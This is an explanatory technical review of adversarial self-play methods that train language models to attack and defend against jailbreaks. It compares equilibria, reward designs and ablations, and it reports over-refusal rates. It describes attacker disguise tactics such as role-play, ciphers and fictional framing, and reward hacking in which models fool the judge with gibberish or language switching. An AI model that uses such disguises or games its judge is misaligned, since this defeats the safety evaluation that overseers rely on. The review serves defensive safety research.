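A mistaken judge causes a different problem, because a response is "safe" in these theorems if the judge gives it a non-negative reward. If the judge mistakes a dangerous response for a safe one, the defender loses nothing by giving it and the attacker gains nothing by seeking it out, so the error can remain at an exact equilibrium.

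To test how much their results depended on one judge, Liu and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a newer classifier, Qwen3Guard, in place of WildGuard. The new model matched or beat the earlier one on all nine tests with harmful prompts, including those that WildGuard scored. This is good evidence that the gains don't come merely from exploiting WildGuard's errors, but it is less informative about dangerous responses that both classifiers would miss.

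Finally, the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training will reach one. Training may cycle instead, and Liu and colleagues say they offer no guarantee of convergence. An approximate equilibrium would still be useful. If neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy, the same two steps show that the defender's average reward on every prompt is at least $-2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and the theorem's original rewards, at most 10% of responses to a plainly harmful request could be unsafe.

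Measuring $\varepsilon$ is difficult because it requires knowing how well the best possible attacker would do. Liu and colleagues take the defender's rate of harmless responses, which settled near 100% during training, as a sign that it approached the safe region. But that rate measures the defender against its own attacker. After training, their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still gave harmful responses to 37.2% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts. An attacker free to send those prompts would gain by switching to them, so the two players were not close to an equilibrium of the theorem's game.

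### One equilibrium, with a penalty for drift

The theorems above leave out the drift penalty. Paulus and colleagues include one for each player in AdvGame and show that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium.

Their argument treats each model as a table, with a separate adjustable probability for every possible output. For each prompt, the defender maximises its average reward minus the penalty. The penalty gives this objective a single peak, so there is only one best set of probabilities. With that defender fixed, the attacker's objective also has a single peak for each seed, so there is only one best attacker and therefore only one equilibrium.

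The best defender has a simple formula. Leaving out the seed, on which the reward also depends, it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $R$ is the defender's reward, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The defender starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. A smaller $\beta$ makes the differences between these factors larger.

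The attacker's formula has the same form, so the attacker keeps some chance of writing any prompt that its reference model could write. At equilibrium, the defender therefore has to respond optimally to all of these prompts. The penalty thus removes the freedom that let the defender always refuse, or give unsafe answers to a prompt the attacker never wrote.

But the defender also keeps some chance of giving any response that its own reference model could give, including unsafe ones. Suppose all safe responses to a prompt earn the same reward, and all unsafe ones earn $\Delta$ less. If the reference model responds unsafely with probability $p_{\text{ref}}$, the equilibrium probability $p^*$ satisfies

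$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\;e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

Paulus and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. At that value, a reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. If the reference model responds unsafely 40% of the time, this reduces the rate to about 8%.

Their judge compares two responses and picks the better one. They assume that the chance of the judge preferring one response over the other is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is that response's reward minus the other's. The table applies both formulas to the same reference model.

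| Reward gap $\Delta$ | How often the judge prefers the safe response | Unsafe responses at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.003% |

The remaining risk is therefore largest on borderline prompts, where the judge does little better than chance. Once the judge picks the safe response fairly consistently, the penalty leaves almost no unsafe responses at equilibrium.

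The penalty matters even less in the other two methods. Liu and colleagues use a weight of 0.01. With both main rewards set to 1, refusing a harmful prompt earns 4 points more than giving a harmful answer, so the formula multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by $e^{-400}$, which is effectively zero. Wen and colleagues set the weight to 0. The drift penalty therefore can't explain why models trained with these two methods still give harmful responses. Incomplete training and poor generalisation are more likely causes.

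The uniqueness proof treats the model as a table in which each response can be changed separately, but updating a neural network to improve its response to one prompt can change its responses to many others. The ideal defender in the proof also knows the seed and whether it is harmful, while the trained defender sees only the rewritten prompt and, as Paulus and colleagues note, has to infer the rest.

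This missing information matters when a request is ambiguous. A question about which medicines are dangerous to take together might come from a worried parent or a poisoner. If the attacker can write the same question from a harmless seed and from a harmful one, the defender's best response depends on how often the attacker does each. The proof of a single equilibrium then no longer applies as written, because the defender's problem has no solution independent of the attacker's strategy.

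## Should one model play both roles?

Liu and colleagues had two reasons for using one model, and the first was to save memory and time. Training two models would either double the memory needed or require constantly moving weights on and off the GPUs. With shared weights, everything, including the judge, fits on four GPUs, and an average run takes two to four hours. Their Llama run took 2 hours 43 minutes, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes for training the same model only as a defender on fixed prompts. Most of the extra time comes from the attacker's rewrites, which increase the number of training examples by half.

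Second, Liu and colleagues argue that when both roles start from the same weights, the model can find and correct its own blind spots, whereas a defender trained against an outside attacker may overfit to the kinds of attack that attacker uses. A model that learns to disguise requests might also get better at recognising disguised ones. This is plausible, but they have not tested it, because none of their comparison runs uses two separate models.

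*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes another method that trains one model in both roles. Its judge scores each reply from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with a forbidden request). The attack reward rises with this score from 0 to 1, and the defence reward is 1 minus the attack reward. The paper argues that opposed rewards stabilise training, because one role's reward can rise only if the other's falls.

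Critics of shared weights think this opposition is the problem.

### The self-consistency argument

La Malfa and colleagues make the most detailed case against sharing. They start from the update to the shared weights $\theta$, which adds a contribution from each role:

$$g_D+g_A=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

As before, $x$ is the attacker's prompt, $y$ is the defender's response and $r$ is the defender's reward. Each $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ term is the direction in which to move the weights to make a piece of text more likely. La Malfa and colleagues call the first term a force that improves the defence and the second a force that improves the attacks. What the forces do depends on the outcome:

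- If the defender resists the attack, $r$ is positive. The first force makes the safe response more likely, and the second makes the failed prompt less likely.
- If the attack succeeds, $r$ is negative. The first force makes the harmful response less likely, and the second makes the successful prompt more likely.

La Malfa and colleagues argue that when an attack fails, the model learns to avoid writing prompts it can already handle but doesn't look for stronger ones, which they call self-consistency. When an attack succeeds, the model strengthens that attack while removing the weakness that made it work. Both changes apply to the same weights, so the researchers expect them to conflict and leave the model mediocre in both roles.

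Two separate models would make the same four changes, so the signs alone don't show that sharing one model causes harm. Any attacker should write fewer prompts that fail and more that succeed, and any defender should correct the responses that lose it points. Sharing causes harm only if a change meant for one role also affects the other.

### What the derivation leaves out

The argument's notation also has a problem. La Malfa and colleagues define the defender's objective $J_D(\theta)$ as the average reward when the shared model plays both roles, and the attacker's objective $J_A(\theta)$ as the average of the negative reward. The two objectives are negatives of each other, so their full gradients add to zero and the model would never change.

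The update above avoids this because it uses only part of each gradient. Changing the shared weights alters both the prompts and the responses, so the full gradient of the defender's objective is $g_D-g_A$. The derivation includes only the effect of the responses in the defender's gradient and only the effect of the prompts in the attacker's. Self-RedTeam does the same in practice, since it trains each role's tokens on that role's reward. The update is therefore right, but its two parts are not the full gradients of the two objectives.

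The distinction matters in the next step, where La Malfa and colleagues ask how a defender update affects the attacker. They answer with the inner product of the two full gradients, a number that is positive when two directions agree and negative when they oppose each other. For exact negatives it can never be positive, whatever the model has learned. With the role-specific gradients, a defender step of size $\eta$ changes the attacker's objective by approximately

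$$\eta\,\langle g_A,g_D\rangle-\eta\,\lVert g_D\rVert^2$$

The second term reflects ordinary competition, in which the attacker loses because the defender has improved. This would also happen if they were separate models. Only the first term comes from sharing one model. If it is negative, learning to defend makes the model worse at writing attacks, while a value of zero means sharing does no immediate harm.

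Different role instructions could keep the first term small, but La Malfa and colleagues leave out the seeds and the instructions that tell the model which role to play. If the model were a table with separate probabilities for every input, the two roles would use different entries and the first term would be exactly zero. A neural network reuses many of the same weights for both inputs, so the size of the term has to be measured.

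*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a numerical analysis in which the two roles' gradients collide when a single model learns both. They collide in the sense that both roles' updates act on the same weights. When each role has its own small set of trainable weights on top of a common model, the collision reappears only if one translates the two roles' updates into changes to that common model. This overlap doesn't by itself make the first term negative, or large enough to matter compared with the second term.

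The attackers' refusals are some evidence that behaviour carries over between roles. Liu and colleagues sampled several thousand attacks from each of their trained models. The attacker refused to write an attack 25.3% of the time with the standard Llama model and at most 0.11% of the time with the three Qwen models. Llama's high rate isn't necessarily due to sharing one model between roles, because Wen and colleagues found that the untrained Llama model also often refuses to rewrite harmful requests.

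The Llama copy with its refusals removed is more informative, because even its attacker refused 7.2% of the time after self-play. Those refusals probably came from the defender's training, which taught the same weights to refuse. Liu and colleagues interpret the lower rate as a sign that training partly corrects Llama's tendency to refuse as the attacker, but the comparison can't show that because only one of the two Llama models had its refusals removed before self-play. The Qwen defenders also learned to refuse more harmful prompts, without making their attackers refuse more. Whether sharing weights makes the attacker refuse therefore seems to depend on the model.

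### One frozen model with two adapters

La Malfa and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, keeps one base model but stops changing it. Each role gets an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the program switches on when the model plays that role. The method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W_{\text{attacker}}=W+B_AC_A,\qquad W_{\text{defender}}=W+B_DC_D$$

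The rank is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $C$, and it controls how much the adapter can change. A matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns contains 4 million numbers, but a rank-16 adapter for it has only 64,000. La Malfa and colleagues put adapters of rank 16 or 32 on the attention and feed-forward layers throughout the network. The adapters add between 0.9% and 3.3% to the size of the Qwen2.5 models.

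The rest of the method closely follows Self-RedTeam. It uses the same role instructions, seed source and judge, and adapts Self-RedTeam's code and reinforcement learning algorithm. The learning rate for the attacker's adapter is a third of the defender's. The largest run, on the 14-billion-parameter model, took five hours on three GPUs.

Because the base model is frozen and each role uses only its own adapter, an attacker update can't change how the defender responds to a given prompt. The attacker still affects the defender's learning by changing the prompts it sees. *Reflections and Fragments* proves that, if the objective is reasonably smooth, a small enough defender update improves the defender against the current attacker. The proof doesn't guarantee that training converges or that the resulting defender is safe.

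With adapters, using one model for both roles also saves little memory. In one setup from the same paper, each copy of a 35-billion-parameter base model occupies 72 GB, while both adapters and the data needed to train them add about 0.5 GB.

### The tournament

La Malfa and colleagues tested the attackers on 100 harmful requests. Each attacker rewrote the requests, a defender replied, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the reply gave substantive harmful help. Each method's attacker first faced the original Qwen models and then, in a cross-play tournament, the other method's defender of the same size.

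| Attacker | Defender | ASR at 3B | ASR at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Adapter | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Adapter | 6% | 6% |
| Adapter | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |

The first two rows give the clearest result because only the attacker changes. The adapter attackers succeeded about twice as often at 3 billion parameters and nearly three times as often at 7 billion. These gaps are too large to be explained by chance, even with only 100 requests.

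The last two rows are harder to interpret because both players change. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the shared-weight defender is "markedly more permissive", but stronger attackers alone could produce most of the gap. The Self-RedTeam defender cut the adapter attacker's success from 35% to 17% at the smaller size and from 24% to 18% at the larger. The adapter defender cut the Self-RedTeam attacker's success from 18% to 6% and from 9% to 6%. The adapter defenders did slightly better proportionally, but the drop from 9% to 6% amounts to three replies. A fair comparison would test both defenders against the same attacker.

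Part of the attackers' gap at 3 billion parameters also comes from the smaller Self-RedTeam attacker failing to do the task. La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to analyse the attacks and found that this attacker often wrote advice on how to improve a prompt instead of an attack. These failures are little evidence of whether the model was holding back attacks it could already resist.

At 7 billion parameters, the Self-RedTeam attacker usually wrote coherent prompts, but they tended to be short and thinly disguised. The adapter attacker more often placed the request inside a longer scenario, such as research, fiction or wellness advice. Its attacks averaged 251 tokens, compared with 90 for Self-RedTeam. At 14 billion parameters, the averages were much closer, at 136 and 122.

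### Does a stronger attacker give a stronger defender?

If sharing weakens the defender by weakening its attacker, the adapter defenders should do better on standard tests, but they are clearly better only at the smallest model size. The table gives the ASRs La Malfa and colleagues measured on four collections of jailbreaks.

| Test | 3B Self-RedTeam | 3B adapter | 7B Self-RedTeam | 7B adapter | 14B Self-RedTeam | 14B adapter |
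|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 23.4% | **12.2%** | 17.8% | **16.9%** | **11.6%** | 13.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 88.5% | **72.1%** | **72.6%** | 75.6% | **66.1%** | 70.6% |
| DAN | 60.3% | **32.0%** | 42.3% | **38.3%** | 46.7% | **44.6%** |
| HarmBench | 15.6% | **8.8%** | 15.6% | 15.6% | **5.6%** | 9.3% |

Seven tests, including three with plain harmful requests, compared the adapters with Self-RedTeam. The adapters won all seven at 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, each method won three and they tied on one. At 14 billion, Self-RedTeam won five and the adapters won two.

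This pattern could mean that larger models have enough capacity to keep the roles apart, or that retraining every weight damages small models. In the same study, the 3-billion-parameter model's average on five reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1% after Self-RedTeam training, but only to 73.8% with the adapters. The larger models lost much less. Comparing a single adapter trained in both roles with two separate adapters would isolate the effect of sharing, but La Malfa and colleagues report no such comparison.

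La Malfa and colleagues got worse results for Self-RedTeam than other groups did. They measured an ASR of 72.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model on WildJailbreak's disguised prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 48.9%. Wen and colleagues tested the published model with a different judge and got 44.2%. For the untrained model, La Malfa's and Liu's groups differ much less, at 89.7% and 86.4%. A difference in prompt format or model version might explain the gap. Until someone explains it, the adapters' advantage over Self-RedTeam remains uncertain even at the smallest model size.

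Adapter training can also collapse. After 50 steps, one 7-billion-parameter model trained at rank 32 answered 90.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of over-refusal. After 100 steps it answered 3.2%, and its ASR was at least 80% on all four jailbreak collections. La Malfa and colleagues say that a typical collapse ends in a string of exclamation marks, so these scores probably reflect nonsense more than dangerous advice. Their main 7-billion-parameter result comes from a rank-16 run that did not collapse. La Malfa and colleagues warn that larger models need careful tuning to avoid this failure, whereas Liu and colleagues kept the same main settings across model families.

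*Reflections and Fragments*, which shares two authors with Self-RedTeam, later used separate adapters on three larger models, with 16 to 35 billion parameters. Its attackers spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking requests. On held-out goals, the trained attacker for Qwen3.6 raised the ASR against the original model from 17% to 29%, and the trained defender lowered the original attacker's ASR from 17% to 7.7%. Each trained role faced an untrained opponent, so these figures separate attack from defence more cleanly than the earlier tournament did. Over-refusal rose in most tests. On harmless WildJailbreak requests, for example, it went from 1.4% to 6.7% for Qwen3.6 and from 0.1% to 10.6% for Gemma 4. The experiments show that separate adapters work on larger models, but they include no shared-weight model for comparison.

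### Two full models

MAGIC, which Wen and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, gives each role its own complete model, as AdvGame does. MAGIC's training takes four GPUs per role.

Even a separate attacker may refuse to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues begin with a supervised warm-up in which it imitates examples of rewritten prompts. The harmful examples come from SorryBench, a collection of 440 plain requests with 8,800 rewrites in 20 styles, including role-play, persuasion, ciphers and translation. SorryBench doesn't include the reasoning behind each rewrite, so Wen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write it. They added 20,000 harmless requests that another model had rewritten to look suspicious.

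Reinforcement learning then alternates between the players in blocks of 15 steps, starting with the defender:

1. With the attacker frozen, it writes one attack for each seed. The defender writes four responses to that attack, and the update favours those that score above the group's average.
2. With the defender frozen, the attacker writes four rewrites of each seed. The defender answers each one once, and the update favours the rewrites that did best.

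Unlike Self-RedTeam's batch-wide average, this comparison doesn't favour responses to easy prompts or rewrites of easy seeds.

The rewards resemble Self-RedTeam's, except that MAGIC uses the original seed's label, not the rewritten prompt's, to determine whether the defender should refuse. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless question, the defender receives 1.5 for refusing it and only 0.5 for answering it safely. An attacker that fails to preserve its seed's meaning can therefore teach the defender to over-refuse. MAGIC has no faithfulness reward to discourage this, although the warm-up and the attacker's instructions should help.

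Other methods with separate models prepare the attacker differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues first train the attacker by reinforcement learning against a frozen defender, so it learns to overcome its own refusals before co-training begins. Wallace and colleagues start both sides from strong reasoning models. Separate weights also let them train one attacker against several defenders, which strict self-play doesn't allow.

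In Wen and colleagues' tests, MAGIC had much lower attack success rates (ASRs) than Self-RedTeam. On WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, MAGIC's ASR was 19.8% against Self-RedTeam's 44.2% for the 7-billion-parameter models, and 7.6% against 40.2% for the 14-billion-parameter models. The larger MAGIC model answered 94.4% of disguised harmless prompts, compared with 99.2% for Self-RedTeam. But Qwen3Guard judged these tests and had also supplied MAGIC's training rewards, while Self-RedTeam had trained with WildGuard. When GPT-4o judged a separate set of attacks on the 7-billion-parameter models, MAGIC's ASRs were 4 to 12 percentage points lower than Self-RedTeam's.

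MAGIC probably produces the better defender in these tests, but the comparison doesn't show whether separate weights explain its lead, because the two methods also differ in their warm-up, training judge and learning algorithm, and in whether the defender uses private reasoning.

### A defender that can attack

One objection to sharing a model, unrelated to gradients, is that releasing the defender also releases the attacker. Self-RedTeam trains a single model in both roles, and Liu and colleagues published the attacker's instructions, so anyone who has the weights can ask the model to play the attacker.

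Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest three precautions. A developer could add a standing instruction to refuse requests that resemble the attacker's template, run a classifier that stops harmful exchanges as the model writes, or require users to accept conditions before downloading the weights. They admit that the instruction can't stop a sophisticated jailbreak. Someone running a downloaded copy can remove the instruction and the classifier, which leaves only the user agreement.

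With separate models or adapters, the developer can release the defender and keep the attacker private. This avoids giving others an attacker already trained against the released model, though they can still train their own.

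## How should the attacker be rewarded?

Self-RedTeam sets the attacker's reward to the negative of the defender's, apart from the format and faithfulness terms. Paulus and colleagues object that this makes the attacker's task too easy, because it can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish. Gibberish neither answers a harmless request nor steers a user away from a harmful one, so the defender scores badly even though the attacker has found nothing dangerous.

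The strength of this incentive depends on how the judge scores nonsense. Self-RedTeam's judge gives yes-or-no labels, and it would probably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal. With both main rewards set to 1, an attacker that got gibberish in response to a harmful prompt would receive 0, which is better than the −2 for a refusal but much worse than the +2 for a harmful answer. With a harmless prompt, the gibberish would count as a harmless answer and the attacker would lose 2 points. The incentive is therefore fairly weak in Self-RedTeam. It would be much stronger in AdvGame, whose judge rates responses from 0 to 10 and puts unreadable ones at the bottom.

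### Swapping the goals

AdvGame's defender should comply on harmless seeds and deflect on harmful ones. Deflecting means engaging with the user while withholding anything that would help with the harmful request. Under the judge's instructions, a plain refusal earns 3 to 5 points for deflection, while a response that redirects the user constructively earns 8 to 10. Self-RedTeam's refusal term instead favours refusing over redirecting on harmful prompts.

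The attacker tries to get the defender to comply on harmful seeds and deflect on harmless ones, the reverse of the defender's goals. The table uses invented scores to show how this reversal changes the attacker's reward on a harmful seed.

| Response | Deflection score | Compliance score | Attacker's reward if zero-sum | Attacker's reward if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful answer | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
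| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe redirection | 9 | 1 | −9 | 1 |

Under the zero-sum reward, the attacker scores equally well whether the defender produces gibberish or a harmful answer, and gibberish may be easier to elicit. The swapped reward rewards the attacker only for the harmful answer. For harmless seeds, it likewise rewards only a deflection, because gibberish is a poor deflection as well as a poor answer.

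One round of AdvGame then runs as follows:

1. The attacker writes two prompts for each seed.
2. The judge checks whether each prompt is faithful to the seed's meaning.
3. The defender writes two responses to each faithful prompt.
4. For each prompt, the judge picks the response that better serves the defender's goal.
5. The judge compares the two winning responses by the attacker's goal, and the prompt behind the better one wins.

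Using the winning responses in the last step trains the attacker against a slightly better defender than the current one. Paulus and colleagues found that this improved the final defender a little.

If only one of the two prompts is faithful, that prompt wins automatically, and if neither is, the program skips the seed. An attacker therefore can't increase its reward by changing the subject, whereas Self-RedTeam's attacker can when the defender is weak and the faithfulness reward is small.

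The judge compares responses as replies to the plain seed request, without the attack in its input, so a disguise can't make the request look innocent. This closes a gap in Self-RedTeam, where a disguise that gets past WildGuard teaches the defender little about refusing. The faithfulness check does take the attack as input, but it also takes the seed, which should make a hidden intention easier to recognise. The check also guards against the over-refusal that MAGIC's rewards can teach when a rewrite changes the seed's meaning.

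### Learning from comparisons

Paulus and colleagues use comparisons because language models are better at choosing between two responses than at scoring each one reliably. Their judge processes both responses together and scores each, but only the ranking affects training.

The models learn from these choices by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no explicit reward. It starts from the formula for the best defender at equilibrium. Nobody can compute that formula's constant $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for any two responses to one prompt, so it cancels when we compare them:

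$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

The left side contains only probabilities that a program can read off the models. The judge's choices carry information about the right side through AdvGame's assumed preference probability, $\sigma(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))$ with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Putting the trained model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ gives the defender's loss for a winning response $y_w$ and a losing one $y_l$:

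$$\mathcal{L}_D=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The attacker's loss has the same form, with two prompts in place of the two responses and the seed in place of the prompt.

At the start of training the model equals its reference, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss with $\beta=0.1$ falls only to about 0.63, so training still pushes the two probabilities apart strongly. If the judge chooses between two responses at random, the updates cancel on average and the model stays where it was.

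Comparing two responses gives a learning signal even when both would receive the same coarse label, as with two refusals of different quality. The drawback is that one response in every pair must win, so if both responses to a harmful prompt are dangerous, the loss still favors the less dangerous one.

### Slowly averaged copies

AdvGame generates its training data with a separate copy of each model, whose weights are a running average of the trained model's weights over recent steps. Paulus and colleagues adapted this from methods that play against a mixture of the current model and its reference model. They suggest that a model trained on its own latest outputs may overfit to recent changes, and that averaging smooths these out.

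How far the copies lag is slightly unclear. The published update is

$$\bar\pi_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\bar\pi_t+\gamma\,\pi_\theta,\qquad \gamma=0.95$$

Taken literally, each new copy is 95% current model and only 5% old copy, so there is little averaging. But Paulus and colleagues call $\gamma$ a decay rate, which usually means the share of the old copy that survives each step. The old copy's share would then halve in about 14 steps. This slower average fits their results better, because removing the copies made a large difference.

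### What the ablations found

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The first three columns are ASRs on collections of jailbreaks, and Arena-Hard measures how well the model answers difficult ordinary requests (higher is better). In the last row, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the preference loss. GRPO compares outputs in groups, as MAGIC does.

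| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Judge scores each response alone | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| No averaged copies | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
| GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |

Averaging made the largest difference on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. AdvGame also returns the averaged copies as its final models, so this row may combine the benefits of steadier training data and of averaging the finished weights. Paulus and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs, but the gaps on WildJailbreak are too large to dismiss.

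The GRPO row is weaker evidence against GRPO than it looks, because that version also lacks the pairwise judge and the averaged copies. On WildJailbreak, it still beats both preference-loss versions that lack only one of these. Adding the averaged copies to GRPO raised its ASR to 55.6% on WildJailbreak and to 63.7% on DAN, well above the untrained model's 36.3%. Pairwise judging improved GRPO's safety but lowered its usefulness. The parts of AdvGame therefore seem to work best together. The preference loss works with training data from a slightly older model, whereas GRPO did better with fresh data.

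GRPO failed in a different way on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The trained defender's ASR on WildJailbreak was 1.5%, but it answered only 45.6% of the disguised harmless requests, down from 98.8% before training. Full AdvGame also over-refused on Llama, answering 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues blame a weak attacker that finds too few disguised harmless requests for the defender to learn to comply with. They point out that Self-RedTeam answered a similar 72.8% when they trained it on Llama. However, Liu and colleagues' own version answered 93.6%, so a Llama attacker doesn't always lead to this much over-refusal.

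None of these ablations tests the swapped rewards. Paulus and colleagues call their GRPO version the closest to Self-RedTeam. It has a lower ASR on WildJailbreak than Self-RedTeam (22.3% against 41.1%), but it also uses separate models and a larger judge. The gibberish argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much the swap contributes.

### Separate reward channels

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, took up GRPO again in June 2026 with a method called AdvGRPO. Their judge, GPT-4.1, scores several properties on separate scales from 0 to 1, which they call channels:

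- Attack success, $\mathcal{A}$, measures how far the defender's response achieves the harmful goal. The response must be on topic, and also either harmful or detailed, to score much above zero.
- Prompt quality, $\mathcal{P}$, measures whether the attacker's prompt is coherent, keeps to the goal and follows the assigned strategy.
- Reasoning quality, $\mathcal{T}$, applies to attackers that reason before writing. It falls to zero if the attacker talks itself out of the task.
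- Helpfulness, $\mathcal{H}$, measures how well the defender answers a harmless request.

On harmful seeds, the attacker receives $\mathcal{A}$ and the defender receives $1-\mathcal{A}$, so their rewards are opposed in much the way that Paulus and colleagues criticise. But gibberish gains the attacker nothing, because an off-topic response has an $\mathcal{A}$ near zero. The problem with gibberish therefore comes from rewarding the attacker for any poor response, and opposed rewards avoid it if the shared score measures harmful help.

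The prompt-quality channel gives the attacker something to learn from when every attack fails. But adding the channels together can let one drown out another. Suppose the attacker writes four prompts for one goal, with these scores:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prompt quality | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Advantage, scores added first | −1.15 | +0.82 | −0.82 | +1.15 |
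| Advantage, channels normalised first | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | +1.41 |

Prompt 2 is well written and achieves nothing, while prompt 3 is clumsy but makes some progress. If we add the scores first, training favours prompt 2 strongly over prompt 3, simply because prompt quality varies more. AdvGRPO instead normalises each channel $c$ within the group before combining them:

$$z_c=\frac{r_c-\mu_c}{\sigma_c+\epsilon},\qquad \hat{A}=\text{normalise}\Big(\sum_c w_c z_c\Big)$$

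Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation in the group, $w_c$ is its weight, and the final normalisation covers the whole batch. With equal weights, progress on the goal now counts as much as good writing. A possible drawback is that tiny differences in a channel, including random variation in the judge's scores, get the same weight as large ones. The change mainly affects the attacker, because each of the defender's groups uses only one channel, either $1-\mathcal{A}$ or $\mathcal{H}$.

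AdvGRPO also trains the attacker alone before co-training the two models. When both started untrained, almost every attack soon failed, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. That left little variation in the rewards for either model to learn from. Training the attacker first avoids this problem. During co-training, the models take turns of ten steps each.

### Which parts of AdvGRPO matter?

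Bullwinkel and colleagues removed each part in turn and trained every version three times. The figures are averages and standard deviations of ASR across the three runs.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| Channels added before normalising | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 |
| Swap after every step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |
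| No head start for the attacker | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |

The full method has the lowest average on every test, and Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that separate normalisation and the head start matter most. They may be right, but with only three runs each, the gaps on WildJailbreak are about as large as their standard errors. The wide spread also means that a developer who trained only once without the head start could get a much better or much worse defender.

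All four versions trained stably, so GRPO can work for co-training. But none of these three parts explains on its own why GRPO was stable here and erratic in AdvGame. The stronger judge may have helped, and training only small adapters may have too.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their AdvGRPO defenders with AdvGame's, using figures copied from Paulus and colleagues. But the two groups measured differently. On XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, the same untrained Qwen model answered 95.6% of harmless requests in Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper and 82.4% in Paulus and colleagues'. Neither method changed its baseline much, so AdvGRPO's apparent lead on XSTest, 95.6% to 81.2%, comes almost entirely from the difference in baselines. AdvGame's lead on WildJailbreak is more convincing. It cut the attack success rate from 69.6% to 8.5%, while the better AdvGRPO defender cut it from 85.9%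 to 21.2%.

That AdvGRPO defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker. With a 7-billion-parameter attacker, the ASR fell only to 31.7%, but the defender answered 95.6% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests, compared with 88.8% after training against the larger attacker. AdvGRPO does not disguise the harmless requests it gives the defender, and it never rewards the attacker for causing a refusal. Training against a stronger attacker may therefore make the defender refuse more disguised requests without teaching it which ones are harmless. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that GRPO narrowed the attacker's range of approaches.

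### Can the models fool the judge?

All these rewards depend on a judge, so both models can gain by exploiting its mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. AdvGRPO's program includes two fixed rules against it, though such rules stop only the tricks that developers have already noticed. In long conversations, the attacker often answered the harmful request itself instead of getting the defender to do so, so the program now sets the prompt-quality score to zero if the prompt contains signs of an answer, such as code blocks or numbered lists. It also gives the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its response to an English request are non-Latin, because the defender could otherwise escape a low score by switching languages. The defender also has a reason to produce gibberish. The measure of attack success, $\mathcal{A}$, gives useless replies to harmful requests a score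 near zero, which keeps the attacker from benefiting from them but earns the defender almost the full $1-\mathcal{A}$.

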